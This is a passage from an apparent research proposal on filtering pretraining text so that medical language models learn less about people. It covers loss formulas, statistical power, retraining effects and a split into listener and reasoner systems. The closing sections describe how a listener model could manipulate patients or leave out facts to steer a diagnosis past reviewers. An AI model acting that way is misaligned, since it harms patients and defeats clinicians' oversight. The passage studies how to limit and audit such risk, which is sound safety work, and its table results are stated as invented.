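In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released models of up to a billion parameters trained on 25 text collections, including one collection with and without posts from Reddit, a discussion forum where many people describe their own lives. Researchers could score the models from these two versions on medical questions and on predictions of behavior, which would give a first hint of what a model learns from such text without any new training.

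### Formulas for the outcomes

Clinical loss is the number of percentage points by which filtering lowers accuracy. It needs a separate figure for each type of question, such as those that depend on test results, on a sensation, on something the patient did, or on a psychiatric history:

clinical loss for a type = unfiltered accuracy − filtered accuracy

overall clinical loss = sum over types of (share of questions × clinical loss for that type)

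Each specialty's share of the test questions should match its share of the work the model will do. Psychiatry and ethics made up only 4% of the small MedQA sample mentioned earlier, so a filter that mainly hurts performance on those topics could barely change the exam score, while the model could still do badly in a clinic with many psychiatric patients.

Human-modeling tests differ in how many answers they offer, so their raw scores aren't comparable. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) deals with the same problem by correcting accuracy for chance. In the usual form of this correction, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

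corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

human-modeling loss = 1 − corrected score of filtered model / corrected score of unfiltered model

If filtering lowers accuracy on two-choice questions from 80% to 62%, the score corrected for guessing falls from 0.60 to 0.24, so the filter has removed 60% of the measured ability. The tests should include predictions of how individuals behave and what reviewers overlook, because false-belief puzzles alone are weak evidence about manipulation.

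Retained physiology is the model's accuracy on questions that don't involve a patient, such as what happens to ACTH when the adrenal glands fail. A good filter should leave this accuracy unchanged. If it falls, the filter has removed medical facts along with the patient narratives.

Researchers can also calculate a compute slowdown for clinical text, physiology text and text about people. Rathi and Radford estimated theirs by training unfiltered models of several sizes and drawing a line through their losses on a logarithmic scale. If the unfiltered model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −α, then for two models trained with equal compute:

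compute slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

With α = 0.05, a 10% higher loss means a slowdown of 6.7 times. With α = 0.1, the same increase means a slowdown of only 2.6 times, so each kind of text needs its own estimate of α. An ideal filter would cause a large slowdown on text about people and a slowdown close to 1 on the other two kinds.

The last measure is a price:

price = clinical points lost / percentage of human modeling removed

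### Three filters with invented results

The next table applies these formulas to three of the filtered versions. All the numbers are invented. The human-modeling test has two choices per question, and the clinical loss is given per ten percent of human modeling removed.

| Version | Clinical accuracy | Human-modeling accuracy | Physiology accuracy | Clinical loss | Human-modeling loss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
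| Unfiltered | 60% | 80% | 70% | – | – | – |
| Masked | 58% | 77% | 70% | 2 points | 10% | 2 |
| No cases | 52% | 79.4% | 66% | 8 points | 2% | 40 |
| Psychological filter | 54% | 62% | 69% | 6 points | 60% | 1 |

Removing all the cases sacrifices too much medical knowledge here for too little reduction in human modeling. The model's physiology score drops because it loses hormone levels and scan results along with the patient narratives, but it still learns about people from the novels and forum posts that remain. If the random-removal version scored 59%, only one of the eight lost points would be due to having less medical text, and the other seven would be due to losing the cases themselves.

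One filter dominates another if it removes at least as much human modeling, causes no more clinical loss, and does better on at least one of the two. Masking and the psychological filter both dominate removing the cases. Neither dominates the other, because masking causes less clinical loss and the psychological filter removes more human modeling.

The psychological filter loses the least clinical performance per unit of human modeling removed, but a hospital that can't accept a loss of more than three points would need a weaker version of it. Each filter has a threshold, and training models at several thresholds gives a trade-off curve, with human-modeling loss on one axis and clinical loss on the other. If a weaker psychological filter lost 2 clinical points and removed 20% of human modeling, it would dominate masking as well. If two filters' curves cross, the better filter depends on how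 much human modeling the developers want to remove.

The ratio of clinical loss to human-modeling loss is unreliable when the human-modeling loss is close to zero. The 2% human-modeling loss in the table comes from a 0.6-point drop in accuracy. On a test with 2,000 questions, the margin of error on that drop would be about 1.8 points. The true ratio could therefore be anything from about 10 upward, and the filter might have removed no human modeling. Researchers should publish both losses and treat the ratio as a summary.

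### How many questions and how many runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60% accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA test questions:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,273) = 0.0137

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.7 points either way. If researchers compare only two models' average scores, the margin on the difference is about 3.8 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 2.7 points.

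The right-hand column shows how large a true difference has to be for a study to detect it 80% of the time, again with a correlation of 0.5.

| Questions | Margin on one score of 60% | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (psychiatry and ethics, at 4% of the test set) | ±13.4 points | 19.2 points |
| 1,273 (MedQA test set) | ±2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 12,723 (all US questions in MedQA) | ±0.9 points | 1.2 points |

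The test set would therefore often miss the two-point loss from masking, and it has far too few psychiatric questions to measure the losses that matter most. Researchers could use all 12,723 questions if they didn't fine-tune on any of them and removed copies from the pretraining text. Even then, only about 500 would cover psychiatry and ethics, so researchers should probably write more on those subjects.

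These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Several versions of one case are not independent, and treating them as separate questions makes the results look more certain than they are. When Miller corrected for groups of related questions in real test results, the standard error grew up to threefold. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

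Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their billion-parameter models three times with different random seeds, and accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 5.5 points from the seeds alone. Training each version three times reduces that margin to about 3.2 points. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of their models only once, so some of the smaller differences they found may be due to chance.

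Scores also fluctuate within a training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Averaging over checkpoints reduces this noise. Glarou and Jaggi averaged their exam-answer scores over four.

Six versions form 15 pairs, and comparing all of them makes a false positive likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies a correction that accounts for every comparison, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

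Showing that a filter does no clinical harm is harder than showing that it does some. Failing to find a loss isn't enough, because a small test misses most losses. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would ignore, say two points, and then check that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. With 1,273 questions and a margin of error of 2.7 points, no result could meet this standard, even if the two models scored exactly the same.

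### Why small models need answer likelihoods

Small models score too close to chance for accuracy to be useful, as in the medical filtering experiments. If a model gets 28% of MedQA questions right, a filter that removed all its medical knowledge would lower its score by only about three points, hardly more than the margin of error. Accuracy can also miss a loss because the probability the model assigns to the right answer can fall from 10% to 1% without changing which option it picks.

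Answer likelihoods also better predict results in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues used them in small models to predict which of two text collections would be better for a billion-parameter model. They were right more than 80% of the time on several tests, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute. Heineman and colleagues found that likelihood-type measures separate differences between models from noise more clearly than accuracy does.

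However, the probability a model gives the right answer, like its prediction loss on text about people, partly reflects how familiar it is with the style. Comparing the right answer with the wrong options removes some of this effect, since the wrong options are usually in the same style. But on half of Magnusson and colleagues' ten tests, these comparisons in small models predicted large models' results less well than the plain probability of the right answer did, so researchers should report both measures.

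SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size Magnusson and colleagues tried, so the human-modeling half of the experiment may need larger models than the clinical half. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took roughly 60 times as much compute as the largest in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and training six versions three times each would take 18 times that. It would use less compute to compare all six versions at a small size, then train only the unfiltered version and those with the two most promising filters at a large size.

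### When the test measures reading instead of knowledge

Most MedQA questions are patient narratives, so a model trained without narratives may do badly on them just because the format is unfamiliar. To check, researchers could ask each question twice, once in the exam's wording and once as a list of findings. Suppose the model trained without narratives scores 52% on the exam wording and 57% on the lists, while the unfiltered model scores 60% on both. Five of the eight points lost on the exam wording would then be due to the form of the question, and three to missing medical knowledge.

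The five points are still a loss if patients will talk to the model. But a nurse or another program could recover them by writing the list, whereas recovering the missing knowledge would require different training.

Many human-modeling tests are stories, so a model can also fail them because it can't follow the story. To check for this, researchers can add a question about each story that doesn't involve anyone's mind. If the test question is where Sally thinks her sandwich is, they can also ask where the sandwich is now. If a model gets the added question wrong, it has failed to follow the story, and its wrong answer about Sally's belief is only weak evidence that it doesn't understand beliefs.

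### When later training restores what the filter removed

Developers train a model further before releasing it, often on data that includes a lot of text about people. To prepare their models for multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford used about 122,000 questions, 72% of which came from RACE, a collection of English reading exams for Chinese schoolchildren. Many of the RACE passages are stories, which could undo a filter meant to reduce human modeling, though they didn't matter for Rathi and Radford's filter because it targeted medicine.

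O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model resisted far less training, but their test only required it to predict medical articles well.

The facts removed in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment were also specialized, and a model may regain an understanding of people faster than it regains facts like those. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for correct answers, reliably brings out theory of mind if the training questions can't be answered with simple tricks. But those models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so they may have had much of the ability before fine-tuning. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning fails to give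 small models a theory of mind that carries over to new kinds of question. A filtered model might therefore behave like the models in either paper, depending on its size and how much the filter missed.

The experiment should measure human-modeling loss right after pretraining, again after the usual training as an assistant, and again after deliberate training on conversations and survey answers. The second measurement is the most relevant to a hospital because it describes the model that patients would interact with.

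### When the prompt brings the story back

A filtered model will still receive patients' stories in its prompts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, even though they had never learned it. None of the defenses the researchers tested stopped an attack that combined supplying this information in the prompt with further training.

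Some of this is desirable in a medical model. If a man says he stopped taking his prednisone because he was afraid of ending up in a wheelchair, the model should be able to use that fact. It learns only about one man's fear, which is much less than knowing what people in general are afraid of. But a hospital might also put hundreds of earlier conversations, or a guide to persuading reluctant patients, into the same prompt.

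Researchers could repeat the human-modeling tests after giving the model a few dozen patient histories to read. If filtering lowered the model's score by 60% without the histories and by 20% with them, the histories would have reversed two thirds of the drop without any retraining. A developer who relied on the filter would then also have to control what goes into the prompt.

### Splitting the work between two systems

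Developers could also give the two jobs to different systems. A "listener" would talk with the patient and write down findings, and a "reasoner" trained without a model of people would use those findings to work out the diagnosis.

In the case of the woman with the racing heart, the reasoner could use her hormone levels and iodine scan to narrow the causes to painless thyroiditis and swallowed thyroid hormone, then ask whether she had taken any hormone. It wouldn't need to know that people forget to mention a friend's diet capsules, because the listener would know this and ask whether she had taken anything at all, including something to lose weight.

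Singh and colleagues tested the handover between such systems, though with the same ordinary model in both roles. Rewriting the patient's account as a clinical vignette corrected 57% of the answers that the models had got right in the clinical voice but wrong in the patient's. Of the answers that had been right in the patient's voice, 20% became wrong. Improving the second stage didn't make up for facts lost in the first. Overall accuracy was 53.1% when the models filled in a fixed schema, 52.7% with an added structured reasoning step, and 50.8% with medical calculators and reference ranges as well.

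One objection is that the risk has moved instead of disappearing, because the listener now has all the human modeling. The listener is also the system that talks with patients, so it is the one best placed to manipulate them. It controls what information the reasoner receives, too, and could change the diagnosis without stating one itself by leaving out any mention of the capsules.

Supporters of the split can reply that the listener could be smaller and more limited than a full medical AI. It could write only findings, keep no memory of earlier patients, and leave treatment plans and persuasion to a clinician. Doctors could compare its list with a recording of the conversation, which is easier than checking a complicated diagnosis. The reasoner would produce the difficult plans and would know little about what its reviewers tend to miss, so the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant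 wanted would still be possible where it is most useful.

Singh and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The benefit of rewriting was unrelated to model size, and it reduced the penalty for the patient's voice from 14.3 points to 5.3 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. But a medical model with 8 billion parameters couldn't produce usable rewrites at all. A small model also isn't necessarily ignorant of people, since the fine-tuned one beat GPT-4o at predicting survey answers.

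The listener's job is also harder than rewriting a finished account. It needs medical knowledge to pick out the remarks that matter, and human modeling to detect when someone is holding something back. Each improvement makes it more like the system that developers were trying to avoid. Dividing the work is even harder for treatment, because the reasoner may recommend restarting prednisone without accounting for the reasons the man would refuse it.

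Researchers could use the six trained models to test the reply directly. They could pair the best filtered reasoner with listeners of several sizes, give each listener the human-modeling tests, and measure how many of the lost clinical points each pair recovers. If a small listener that does poorly at predicting and persuading people recovers most of them, the split is worth having. If only a large and socially skilled listener does, the hospital would be running the kind of system it had tried to avoid, in addition to the reasoner.
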